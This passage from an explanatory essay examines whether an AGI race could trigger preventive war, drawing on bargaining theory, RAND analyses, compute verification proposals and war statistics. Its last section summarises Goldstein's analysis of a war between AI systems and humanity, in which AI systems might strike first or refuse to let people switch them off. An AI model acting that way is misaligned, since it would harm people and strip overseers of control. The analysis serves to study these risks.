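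Sabotage may also only delay the shift. Suppose A could hold back B's gain for one period with little loss to itself. A would then face the same choice with five periods left, when war would be worth 190 and peace at most 190. A would no longer gain by attacking, but only because so few periods remained. If the province kept yielding for many more periods, A would have to sabotage B repeatedly, and B might fight back.

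B could also make its projects harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people.) Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But better security also keeps out thieves and terrorists, so a government could have innocent reasons for security measures that alarm its rivals.

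### Would the lead decide a war?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into a huge lead. Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies the example, doubts that even a huge lead would decide a war between nuclear powers. He makes this argument in a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

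Like Horowitz, Fearon doubts that AI would let an attacker disarm a nuclear power. Such an attack would have thousands of steps that nobody could fully rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys, choose its movements at random and disconnect its command systems from other networks. Even a near-perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as an undersea drone or smuggled cargo. North Korea has a minuscule economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects this to remain true even if AGI makes its enemies far richer.

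He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which size and strength matter most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Nuclear weapons would therefore weaken A's motive for preventive war, because A would keep more of its bargaining power after B's gain and because fighting now could be far more destructive. In the example, A attacks only if each side would lose less than 20 units of a prize of 600, and a nuclear war would surely destroy more than that.

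Fearon also expects a delay between thinking of a weapon and being able to use it. A country still has to build factories, train its forces and settle arguments over money and priorities, and AGI will not end those arguments. If he is right, power will shift more slowly than AI improves, so states will have more time to adjust the terms of peace.

This argument is strongest when a nuclear state's own survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well in battle might seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. For instance, China could use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that if AI seemed to threaten nuclear forces, states would build new weapons and change how they deploy them, which could be dangerous in itself. He acknowledges that he is guessing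 when he says few leaders would attempt a disarming strike.

### What leaders believe about AI

A leader can start a preventive war over a shift in power that would never have happened. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual rate of progress. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation will still be possible after AGI, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be safe from it may attack.

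In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine which conditions make a preventive attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they conclude that the race raises the risk of war if people believe in powerful AI. This makes advising governments difficult, because leaders who hear that superintelligence is coming may take its dangers more seriously but also become more afraid of each other.

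American politicians in both main parties generally compare the competition with China to the Cold War, according to AI Frontiers, and Chinese laboratories describe their ambitions in terms of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a government can want to lead without believing that coming second would ruin it, and only that belief gives it a strong reason to start a war.

Mueller also suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if they expected to copy the technology and use it more effectively. An attack would then destroy the research they hoped to exploit. In the example, A would similarly expect to recover its strength soon after B's gain. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

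Sarah Kreps, who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks a fast race might be safer than a slow one. She argues that states have more chances to miscalculate when they spend a long time not knowing how advanced their rivals are, while a faster and more open race could give them a shared understanding of the risks. The example suggests the opposite, because A attacks when the shift is sudden but can settle when it is gradual.

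The two arguments concern different causes of war. Speed may shorten the period in which states misjudge each other, but it leaves less time to adjust the terms of peace. If AI produces a large military advantage, the sudden shift seems the greater danger, because A has no reason to trust B's promises even if it knows exactly what is coming.

### Reducing the motive

B also has reason to prevent the war, because it expects only 350 units from fighting. If B limited its growth so that A's later chance of winning was 25 per cent, it could offer A up to 235 units and still keep at least 365. A would have to be able to check the limit and know that B could not suddenly abandon it.

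Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests verifying such limits by accounting for how companies and countries use large stocks of computing power. Inspectors would try to reduce unaccounted-for computing power, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level. This is practical only for the most advanced systems, which need the most computing power. It also would not remove the danger, described in AI Frontiers, that a breakthrough makes much less computing power sufficient.

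Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control would work for AI, because military and civilian AI are often nearly identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and foreign markets. Distinguishable military systems would help rivals judge each other's strength, but a country could still gain a large economic lead from civilian AI and turn it into military power later.

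Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into protection, threats of punishment and reassurance. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can strike whatever weak point remains. Punishment requires the victim to identify the attacker, which is hard after covert sabotage. Only reassurance, for example by sharing technology, addresses a rival's fear of being left behind, but the leading country has to give up some of its advantage.

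A country can also prepare to live with a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If such preparations raised A's chance of winning a later war from 20 to 25 per cent, A would no longer gain by attacking early. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

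### How likely is such a war?

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND consider preventive war alongside five other possibilities in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025):

- **New opportunities.** Leaders whose countries gain a large advantage from AI may think they can now attack successfully.
- **Preventive war.** Leaders may attack to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
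- **Cheaper aggression.** AI may reduce the human and material costs of war.
- **Unrest at home.** AI may cause economic and social upheaval, and leaders may start a conflict abroad to distract people from it.
- **Accidents.** AI may take military actions that nobody intended.
- **Bad advice.** AI systems may give leaders incorrect or very hawkish recommendations.

They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards limit the risk further.

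These are good reasons to doubt that AI alone would cause a great-power war, though each has limits. Human oversight can prevent an accident, but it does not stop a leader who chooses preventive war. Nuclear deterrence does not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. The conclusion also covers only major wars, so it does not rule out cyberattacks, assassinations or a single air strike on a data centre.

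In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The attack was limited and did not become a large war, so it does not appear in the lists researchers use to count preventive wars.

Lindley estimates that 29 per cent of 79 wars were preventive or pre-emptive, which is a rough guide to how common the motive has been. Contented states started 15 of the wars, or 19 per cent, against dissatisfied ones. In another 11, both sides were labelled as having the same attitude to the status quo, so the motive was less clear. Including all 11 would bring the share to 33 per cent.

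The initiators in the 15 clearer cases were relatively weak, so Lindley used the average strength of the initiators in the 11 unclear cases to estimate that about eight of those cases belonged with the clearer ones, for a total of 23 wars. This is a reasonable guess, but a weak state can attack for other reasons, so weakness is poor evidence of what its leaders feared.

The share of clearer cases rose from 15 per cent of wars in 1816–1900 to 30 per cent in 1946–97, though the second figure represents only about seven wars. Over the whole period, Lindley's totals amount to one preventive or pre-emptive war every eight to twelve years. These totals don't measure how often a shift in power leads to war, because he did not count the many times a country grew stronger without being attacked.

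### War between AI systems and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to a war between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have roughly human-level power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

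Humanity would be the declining side, like A in the example. AI capabilities tend to grow as developers use more data and computing power, and Goldstein warns that they may sometimes jump or grow faster as AI systems improve themselves. People might therefore want to fight while they could still win, and AI systems that expected this might attack first.

Some compromises would change the balance of power. AI systems would become weaker if they agreed to let people switch them off, and stronger if people allowed them to improve themselves. Either concession could leave the side that made it less able to resist the next demand. Finland feared this when the Soviet Union asked for Finnish islands in 1939.

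The two sides might also disagree about who would win, since no earlier war would show how AI systems fight. Many people might not believe that AI systems could be a party to negotiations.

Goldstein thinks such a war would be hard to limit once it began. He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

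States can build this confidence around limits that both sides recognise, such as a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for the same restraint. Data centres may also be in cities, which would make them hard to attack without killing people.

AI systems might also lack a government that could make and enforce a peace agreement. Goldstein answers that they could develop one, or fight without one as guerrillas do in civil wars. War might therefore be possible without a government, but a settlement would be harder to reach because people would have to bargain with many separate systems.

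Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a stake in peace through property rights, a place in democratic institutions or even a territory such as Antarctica. But property and territory would make AI systems more powerful, so granting them could add to the shift in power that gives people a reason to attack. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities avoids this problem, and people are in a better position to limit a rival's growth than any declining state has been, because for now they decide which AI systems to build and how to train them.
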